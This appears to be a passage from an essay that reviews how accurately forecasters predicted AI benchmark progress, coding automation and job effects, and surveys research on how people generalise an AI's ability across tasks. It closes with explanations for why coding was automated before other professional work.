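| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because one advance in training can raise every score. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about 3 chances in 100,000 of all four happening, and the specialists' about 1 in 500. Both groups may have made one large mistake about how fast language models would improve, which affected all four forecasts. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. On average, individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that continued the existing trend.

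By 2025 some forecasters had caught up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had answered a survey around the start of that year:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's reference score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
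| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who called computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were not typical, since they came mainly through a newsletter and X posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Even so, they were too optimistic about only one benchmark, the software test. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress overall than occurred. The AI Futures Project's later review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.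 The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%.

In 2026 AI again progressed faster than several forecasts had predicted. When the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey opened on 20 April, METR's figure for the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected rise had happened in under three weeks.

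Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, has scored her own forecasts for a wider range of tasks. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier one by the end of the year and 20% for each harder one. She reviewed these forecasts in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI was clearly ahead of her expectations in mathematics. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and others had settled more than a dozen open research questions. Progress in planning was closer to what she expected. She could not tell whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, and organising a wedding for 100 was clearly still beyond such agents.

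Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities for the ten tasks implied about five successes by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5). By mid-August she counted roughly four, two of them with reservations, which is early but not astonishing. Ten tasks are too few to show much about the difference between mathematics and event planning. She also noted that she had picked tasks easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

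### Amodei on code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he thought that in three to six months (June to September 2025) "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He also predicted that AI would eventually do everything people can do in every industry, but he gave no date for that.

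If he meant everyone's code, the forecast failed. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers put on the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024. A rise to 90% within nine months would have been extraordinary, and nobody has reported one.

The forecast was more accurate inside Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei said that it was "absolutely true" there and at some other companies, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. From public statements and private conversations, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects, and closer to 90% if single-use scripts were also counted. He expected the share of merged code written by AI to reach 90% between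 December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast.

Greenblatt also measured the error in Amodei's forecast, which was moderate by this measure. He read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. Greenblatt thought he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. A forecaster wins one bit by giving twice as much probability to what happened (log₂(0.70 / 0.35) = 1), so Greenblatt would have put the chance of failure at a little over 70%.

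In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", but he called the share of lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". He said AI might write 90% of the lines, and later all of them, before it did 90% of a software engineer's tasks, and that a 90% fall in demand for engineers would come later still. In his view, people had mistaken the claim about lines of code for one about demand for engineers. Greenblatt similarly guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

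### Two forecasts about office work

Amodei's forecast about jobs is not yet due. On 28 May 2025 Axios reported his warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That range began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030. Anyone will be able to check the unemployment rate. The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to score because there is no list of jobs or starting year for the count, and "could" allows for almost any outcome.

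Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a firmer forecast in a Financial Times interview in February 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying of the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI". He gave a timeframe of 12 to 18 months, which ends between February and August 2027.

Suleyman's forecast has a firm date, but its wording is vague. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the hours they take, and the two measures may give very different results if the longest tasks prove the hardest. "Fully automated" could describe what AI is able to do or what firms have handed over to it. Suleyman spoke of tasks, whereas Fortune (2026) presented the forecast as 18 months until law and business graduates were "out of luck". By August 2027, one reader could fairly call the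 forecast true because AI drafts most kinds of contract well, while another could fairly call it false because law firms still pay people to draft them.

### Test scores, use and jobs

Whether forecasts of AI test scores were too low or too high has depended on who made them and when. Superforecasters in 2022 predicted far too little progress, enthusiasts in 2025 were nearly right, and *AI 2027* predicted too much. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, also found that most of the published predictions it checked for 2025 had overestimated AI, though it noted that people who expect impressive progress are more likely to publish. Invited panels and people who volunteer forecasts can therefore err in opposite directions in the same year. Nearly all the tests concerned mathematics, software or questions with known answers, so a forecaster who was too cautious about them may not have been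 too cautious about AI's ability to give legal advice.

Fewer forecasts cover the use of AI, and they erred in both directions. Even people who expected extraordinary progress underestimated the AI companies' revenue by almost half, while Amodei overestimated how quickly AI would write his own company's code. The two cases measure different things, since revenue is what customers paid, not the work they got done. In the 2022 tournament, the same people who underestimated language models overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, with median forecasts at least 30 times too high. Those machines have to be built and paid for, so they may be a better comparison for reorganising a hospital than a mathematics test is.

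Almost no forecasts about AI's effect on jobs can be scored. Hinton's advice about radiologists proved wrong, but it covered only one profession. Some of the 421 forecasters expected public concern to jump in 2025, partly because AI would disrupt employment. Concern barely moved, but it is only an indirect sign of lost jobs. The best-known recent forecasts have not reached their final dates. A study for Open Philanthropy, also by Muehlhauser, found that people making long-range forecasts often word their claims too loosely to judge and rarely attach probabilities. Shorter-range forecasts can also be hard to judge. The State of AI Report (2026) graded ten predictions from the year before and marked five as "partial".

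In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, panellists forecast what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies will have a year's experience or less in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The median expert expects the share to stay close to its present low level. Anyone with the hiring records will be able to check the 2026 forecast once the year is over, but the question covers only the industry where coding agents arrived first.

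## Experiments and surveys on how people judge AI from one task to another

People often judge an AI system by the one thing they have seen it do. Someone who has watched it build a working app may expect it to be good at legal research too. This kind of inference usually works for people, because a person who is good at one kind of mental work tends to be better than average at others. An employer who sees an applicant solve a hard problem therefore learns something about how the applicant would do at other tasks. The same may not hold for AI systems, so researchers have to measure how strongly an AI system's abilities at different tasks are correlated.

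A small calculation shows how the inference works. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is "able". Able systems pass each task with probability 0.9, and other systems pass with probability 0.2. Before seeing any results, the observer should put the chance of a pass at

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If the system passes one task, the probability that it is able rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. The chance that it will pass a second task becomes

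0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77.

This is correct if a single ability governs both tasks. But if the two skills are unrelated, passing the first task is no evidence about the second, and the whole rise from 0.55 to 0.77 is an error caused by the observer's false assumption, even though the arithmetic is right.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a model's performance on one question to predict its performance on another. They call the rule people follow the "human generalization function". Participants recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark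 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and business.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that would change it, so their data overstate how often people generalise. They also trained a program to predict when people would revise their estimates. Its predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These results are evidence against the idea that any impressive performance makes people expect success everywhere. Someone who extrapolates from coding to law probably sees the two as related, or thinks the system is generally clever.

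When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly answered an economics question that involved a calculation. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a plain arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong.

Vafa and his co-authors also explain how a better model can do worse in use. On a benchmark the mix of questions is fixed, so a model that can answer everything its rival can, and more besides, never gets a lower score. In use, people choose the questions, and performance is

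Σ *h*(*x*) × *t*(*x*),

where *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not, and *h*(*x*) is the share of use that people give to that question. A better model raises *t*, but it may also change *h* by tempting people to ask it things it cannot do.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three types. It gets 200 right, twice as many as the first model, but it also gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 33% instead of zero. The user is worse off with the better model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which is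 often true of medical advice but seldom true of ideas for a birthday present.

The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. The researchers scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, came first with 0.569 when right and wrong answers counted equally. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca came first with 0.392. At that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong, which was roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. GPT-4 also gets hardly any credit for making fewer mistakes. A program predicted these confidence levels for 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence that GPT-4 would have been worse to use.

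Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which a worker with limited time decides how much attention to give each project. If she overrates the AI, she gives each project too little attention and takes on more of them, and over some range a larger AI model can lower the total she achieves. If she underrates it, a larger AI model still helps, but less than it could. The mathematical model includes no data on how often people overrate AI.

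### Expecting one general ability

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues studied whether people think an AI system has several separate abilities or one general one. Each of 203 American participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the people they were compared with.

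Participants who received no feedback expected the AI system to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, and another person to get only 0.8 more. The other participants saw the true scores after every set, and their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets. Even after all 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 of a question higher than equally accurate people.

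To study beliefs about separate topics, the team applied item response theory to the scores that participants had guessed. This method from educational testing uses test scores to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty. Participants noticed that AI systems had strengths and weaknesses, but they expected abilities in different topics to be much more strongly correlated in an AI system than in a person, when the actual correlations were similar. For example, participants judging the weaker AI systems lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round, although on average they had been underestimating the systems at mathematics and video games.

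Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the assumption behind extrapolating from coding. Feedback corrected most of the participants' error about how good the AI systems were overall, but much less of their belief that the systems were about equally good at everything. However, the participants were judging trivia scores, and the systems were older and far weaker than current models.

### Hard successes and easy mistakes

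How much people infer from a success also depends on how hard the task looks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are hard for AI too. Under that assumption, success at a hard task is strong evidence of ability, and failure at an easy one is strong evidence against it.

The earlier example can be extended to show this. Suppose able systems pass a hard task half the time and other systems pass it 5% of the time, while on an easy task the rates are 99% and 80%. The observer, who starts at 0.55, would then expect the system to pass a second task of ordinary difficulty with these probabilities:

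| First task | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Easy | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Most people find programming hard, so an observer who reasons in this way will be very impressed by a system that can program.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested their proposal with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82% of them right and people got 67%. ChatGPT was about as likely to solve problems that people found hard as those they found easy. The researchers then paid participants to predict the results, 222 of them for a randomly chosen person and 911 for ChatGPT. For each ten-percentage-point rise in people's failure rate on a problem, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of success by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was about zero,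 so participants corrected for only about half of the difference between ChatGPT and a person. They also raised their estimates more after ChatGPT solved a hard problem, and lowered them more after it failed an easy one.

In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw the result each time. People succeeded on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI system succeeded on 66% of both. Participants then chose who should do ten problems of each kind. The best choice was to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, but 34% of those who had worked with a chatty AI system with a name gave it all 20. When the researchers presented the same system as a plain "black box", 15% did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

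The best split of the problems between people and AI would produce about 14.4 correct answers out of 20, AI alone about 13.2, and people alone about 10.1. Someone who saw the AI system fail a few easy problems and refused to use it would therefore have lost about 4.3 correct answers, compared with about 1.2 for someone who gave it every problem.

The same habit can make people underrate AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes that a parenting chatbot had made with real users. All of these answers were useless, but some came from a misunderstanding that a person might also have had. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for instance, a humanlike mistake would be to explain where to install one, and a stranger mistake would be to discuss brands of baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger kind, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of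 the others. Most of the chatbot's answers overall were very useful. A lawyer who sees a model invent a court case might likewise conclude that it is no good at contracts. Raux said in an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025) that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes".

### Later experiments and professional work

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's beliefs about an AI assistant from one task to the next. The 240 American participants worked with the assistant on grammar, travel plans and questions about pictures, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task and estimated after each one how likely the assistant was to be right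 next time.

Participants carried their opinions of the assistant from one task to the next. Each extra ten points of confidence at the end of one task went with three to four more points at the start of the next. At that rate, a person who finished a task believing that the assistant was 90% accurate would begin the next one expecting its accuracy to be 18 to 24 points higher than a person who finished at 30% would. Within a task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as they should have.

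The researchers seem too strict in treating any carry-over between tasks as irrational, because participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant and could reasonably take good performance on one task as some evidence about the next. The experiment is better evidence that first impressions last. It also can't show how people judge the newest models, since the researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses the same 7,200 trials, so it is not an independent replication.

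Researchers can make the same mistake as the participants. Some scientists use language models to simulate people in studies, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns them that a model may correctly define what a metaphor is and then fail to recognise one. A person who could give the definition would rarely have that trouble. Sceptics can err in the other direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single failure does not prove that an ability is missing, because the wording of the question or the required format may have caused it.

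Participants in these experiments judged AI on benchmark questions, trivia, school mathematics, parenting advice and short everyday tasks, not on professional work such as handling a merger or treating a patient. Professionals may judge better in their own field, where they know which tasks are similar. But Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which management consultants who had access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

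Programmers can also misjudge AI's effect on their own work. Qi and Wang describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced open-source developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They worked 19% more slowly with the tools, yet afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them time. The trial dates from 2025 and its tools are long out of date, so it is weak evidence of how fast developers work with AI now. But it shows that a sincere first-hand report like Shumer's can be mistaken about how much AI is helping.

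### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

Surveys can show whether people who work closely with AI expect more from it than others do. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives further figures, including the averages for people's own work and the growth rates below.

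| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
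| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the growth rates by putting each person's answers into an economic model, so the rates are not people's own forecasts. Beliefs about time saved accounted for more of the gap than anything else.

The public sample came from an opt-in online panel, so it left out adults who do not use the internet. The researchers weighted it to match the adult population and dropped "don't know" answers, which made up 12–21% of responses depending on the question. People who were unsure may have expected less from AI than those who answered. When the polling firm repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the implied growth rate barely changed, but the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%.

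Sacher and colleagues found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong in each group. They think the two groups share much the same theory of the labour market but have different experience of what AI can do. If so, a typical member of the public who came to expect AI to do 75% of their own job would expect roughly as much unemployment as the staff do.

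### Over-generalising or seeing change earlier

The survey results could mean that Anthropic's staff are over-generalising from unusual jobs that suit AI well, or that they are seeing changes that will reach other workplaces later.

The link with unemployment is some evidence that people generalise from their own jobs, but it suggests that the public does this about as much as the staff. It doesn't prove that either group does, because someone who thinks AI is improving quickly for any reason, such as a newspaper article, will probably give high answers to both questions. The question behind the 75% figure was about the respondent's own work, so the figure is not an extrapolation to other professions. A software engineer at Anthropic would be extrapolating if they assumed that an accountant's job would change just as much.

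Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the AI agents that staff ran interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts, while junior staff made up a smaller share of its technical hires. The sales and contract figures are the most relevant here because they come from outside programming, but they are also the hardest to interpret, since a sales team closes more deals per person whenever demand for its product grows faster than the team does.

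The evidence on code is better. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of that report, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters' code output rose considerably after they began using agents. But the engineers were not assigned agents at random, as the report notes, and those whose work best suited agents may have started first.

Some companies outside the AI industry may be moving in the same direction. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Because all 58 were Anthropic's customers, the interviews can show that such changes happen elsewhere but not how common they are.

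Staff may therefore be right about their own workplace but wrong about how soon others will resemble it. Or they may be too optimistic about their own as well, as Amodei was about Anthropic's code. According to Park's summary, staff and the public also broadly agreed about what AI could do in August 2026. This counts against the view that the gap comes from experience, because people who had seen more of what AI can do should have rated its present abilities higher. The large difference in reported time savings fits that view better, although such reports can be wrong, as they were for METR's developers.

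A separate survey casts more doubt on the role of personal experience. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the company began asking Claude users whether their use of AI shaped their expectations. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, Anthropic found expectations about the pace of progress "strikingly consistent" across groups, regardless of experience. If people based their forecasts mainly on what AI had done in their own jobs, programmers should have expected faster progress than people whose work AI had hardly touched. Perhaps Claude users share a general view of AI's progress, picked up from the news or from one another.

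### One's own job and other people's

People may also think AI is better at other people's jobs than at their own. The evidence is suggestive, but few surveys ask the same people comparable questions about both. In a survey of 5,273 American workers in October 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% were worried about how workplaces would use AI, while only 32% thought it would mean fewer job opportunities for them personally. A 2015 Pew survey found a wider gap. About 65% of Americans expected that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work people did at the time, yet 80% of workers expected their own type of job to still exist in its current form. Both groups could have been right if automation mainly affected a minority of jobs, but many of the workers probably thought of themselves as exceptions.

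Recent surveys still find a difference between personal and general expectations. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of over 7,300 American adults, who on the whole expected AI to help the economy grow without creating jobs. In Anthropic's survey, 39% of the public thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of workers thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their own work. The gap is striking, though the answers can be consistent because a discovery is a single achievement and a job involves many tasks.

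Vanity may be one reason people expect AI to struggle more with their own job than with other people's, but Kelly's participants expected AI to beat them easily at trivia. How much people know about each job may matter more. A nurse knows about the phone calls, missing forms and frightened relatives in nursing, but may picture an accountant simply adding up figures. However, Forsythe's study of knowledge engineers showed that people can have an inaccurate picture even of their own job.

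If outsiders do underrate the variety in a job, programmers are poorly equipped to forecast how AI will affect lawyers. Lawyers know the work better, but they have reasons to hope that AI cannot do it.

### Financial interest

Some people have a financial reason to expect too much from AI, or to say that they do. Feigenbaum and Shumer were both in the AI business when they made their forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind Anthropic's employment report, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. The same doubt applies to the expectations survey, which Anthropic published the same day as the report. A forecast that AI will do most office work may frighten the public, but it also gives investors reason to expect an enormous market.

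Financial interest cannot fully explain why people generalise too far from AI's performance on one task. In experiments by Kelly's team and by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants earned more for accurate predictions but still generalised too far. The investors who sold shares in legal publishers in February 2026 also stood to lose money if they had overestimated the threat from AI.

It is harder to say how much self-interest shapes the views of people who work for AI companies. Anthropic polled its staff internally, which gave them less reason to exaggerate than a press interview would have. But sincere employees can still be influenced by the hope that their company will succeed. Their views may also have led them to the job, since people who already expect AI to transform the economy are more likely to join an AI company.

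A useful test would compare the staff with people who use the same tools heavily but have no stake in the company. Anthropic's survey of Claude users comes fairly close. According to The Decoder, half of them said AI could already handle half of their work. The average American worker expected AI to be able to cover only 28% of theirs by 2030. Most Claude users presumably own no part of Anthropic, so their answers suggest that people can have high expectations without a financial reason. But people whose work suits AI are more likely to become regular users, so their answers may be accurate for their own jobs but a poor guide to anyone else's.

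## Why coding came early, and what transfers in training

How well AI's success at coding predicts its success in other professions depends partly on how companies trained AI to code. If the training relied on something that only software has, similar progress in other professions may take a long time. If training on code also makes a model better at other work, AI may improve in those professions without training specific to them.

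### Learning from tests

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, usually including a good deal of code. Developers then train it further. For coding, much of this later training is reinforcement learning on checkable work:

1. The model receives a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and makes several attempts at it.
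2. Another program runs each attempt against tests that someone prepared beforehand and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat the failures.
4. The cycle starts again with other tasks.

A common version of the method compares several attempts at the same task. If a model makes eight attempts and two pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can do only some of the time.

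Nobody has to write a correct solution, and a computer can apply the tests quickly. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. In one run, the program marked about 61,000 attempts in roughly three hours.

### A failing test and a weak clause

If a model writes a sales tax program that taxes exempt goods, a test with an exempt item fails within a second, and the fault is clearly in that attempt.

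Now suppose the model drafts a clause limiting a supplier's liability and leaves a gap in it. Nobody may notice unless the parties have a dispute, perhaps five years later. Even then, a court might read the clause generously, or the supplier might settle to keep the customer. Most clauses never lead to a dispute, so a weak one usually looks as good as a strong one. By the time a dispute was resolved, the developers would have replaced the model several times, and they would have learned about only one clause.

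Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, starts from the observation that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that developers can train AI more easily on tasks that are easier to check, and that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to check. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese summary of the post, lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking. Software meets them much better than the clause does:

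| Condition | Program with tests | Liability clause |
|---|---|---|
| There is an objective right answer | It passes or fails | Good lawyers may disagree |
| One check takes seconds | Usually | Possibly years |
| Many answers can go through at once | Thousands | The parties sign one version |
| The result reflects true quality | Mostly | Weakly, since much else affects a dispute |
| Answers can be ranked | By the share of tests passed | By expert opinion |

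Recording the right answers in advance can make a task easier to check. Lawyers could go through a thousand old contracts and record which ones let a party withdraw if the other is sold. A program could then grade a model's attempts to find those clauses as easily as it checks arithmetic. But it could not grade the model's advice on whether a client should accept such a clause.

Software tests have faults too. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), training models to choose the best of several candidate answers produced smaller gains for code than for mathematics, partly because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests and a sound one can fail for a trivial reason. *GlyphBench* (2026) likewise reports slower, noisier learning on code than on mathematics from the same starting model, though the two sets of problems were not matched. Ease of checking alone therefore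 does not explain why coding came before mathematics.

### Four explanations for coding's lead

According to Kahn, Shumer says AI became good at coding early because AI companies worked on it first, to help them build their next models. Shumer says they can now turn to other fields. In *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, by contrast, Vivek Haldar argues that other professions should expect slower progress. He says the engineers who build coding agents also use them all day, so they run into the faults and can fix them, and that no other profession has this overlap between builders and users.

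The disagreement is over whether AI companies can buy knowledge of work they don't do themselves, as they are trying to do. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) cites reports that Meta records employees' keystrokes and screens to train agents, and that start-ups build imitation workplaces with email, chat and a web browser for agents to practise in.

Wei attributes AI's early success at coding to checkability. Peake (2026), in *AI Came for the Coders. Understanding Why Tells Us Who's Next*, adds that people must also agree on what is valuable. Nearly everyone agrees that software should work, but he counts poetry among the things that people value differently, even though a machine could grade them.

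Haldar also points to public data. Programmers have published their code, along with manuals, reviews of one another's work and accounts of what went wrong. A model can therefore learn from text how programmers work, for example that they run the tests after making a change. He contrasts this with manufacturing, energy and drug discovery, where professionals publish little about their daily work.

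The last explanation is that programming involves little tacit knowledge, which experts have never written down and may be unable to explain. Haldar thinks a company that wants to build an agent for lawyers must employ lawyers or spend a long time with them. The knowledge engineers of the 1980s did the same, with mixed results. Recording professionals at their screens may capture some of what they could not describe in an interview, but keystrokes don't show why a lawyer deleted a clause.

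These explanations lead to different forecasts:

| Reason for coding's lead | Work that should follow soon | Work that should lag |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' attention | Whatever AI companies choose to pay for, such as law and finance | Fields with few wealthy customers |
| Checkability | Payroll, tax calculation, data entry | Negotiation, therapy, management |
| Public data | Legal research, questions answered in medical journals | Manufacturing, work in confidential files |
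| Little tacit knowledge | Work that follows written procedures | Work that people learn by apprenticeship |

Coding scores well on all four counts, so we cannot tell from its success which mattered most. Law and payroll are more informative. Law has rich customers and an immense published literature, but much of its work is hard to check. Payroll is easy to check, but few payroll clerks describe their work online. If AI masters law before payroll, checkability matters less than Wei thinks.

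Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to measure how suitable each occupation is for reinforcement learning. They had a language model score 17,951 tasks from a US government database on eight features, including how easily someone can check the result and how easily software can simulate the setting. Tasks that need a body scored zero. On a scale of 0 to 100, computing and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, office support 53.2, business and finance 50.4, and construction 7.6. The highest-scoring occupations were data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks, at 75 to 76. Tax preparers scored 71.

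On these figures, coding is near the top but hardly an outlier. The index may understate the importance of checking, because it gives all eight features equal weight. A task that scores 8 out of 10 on everything gets an index of (8 − 1) / 9 × 100 ≈ 78. If its score for checking falls to 2, the average becomes 7.25 and the index is still 69, even though a developer might have no usable reward for training AI on it. Checking was also one of the two features on which tasks scored lowest. Two other language models ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97, but models that learned from similar text could share the same mistakes. Nobody has yet compared these careful guesses about what AI could learn with its actual progress.

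### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of a second field following coding. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2026 they produced hundreds of important results, some on questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI also used 88 hours of computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize.

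Wei's law predicts this. It fits less well with the idea that companies train AI mainly on what helps them build the next model, since a theorem about fluids is much less useful to an AI company than better code. But mathematics also has a large public literature, and AI companies gave it a lot of attention because famous problems make good publicity. The order of events also doesn't show that coding ability caused the mathematical results, because developers applied the same kind of training to both fields, and either could have advanced without the other.

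AI's progress within mathematics has been uneven, and the pattern may be more useful to a forecaster than the headline results. Patel accepts that AI has done best at the most checkable parts, such as finding counterexamples. Checking a proof can be quick, but deciding whether a new concept was worth inventing may take a century, as Patel discussed in June with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a prize problem without those abilities.

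Legal work could divide in a similar way. A system might become excellent at finding every contradiction in a 300-page agreement, which a second reader can confirm in minutes, while remaining unreliable at predicting which concessions a client will regret. An employer who mainly needed to find contradictions would find that system extremely valuable.

### Code in pretraining

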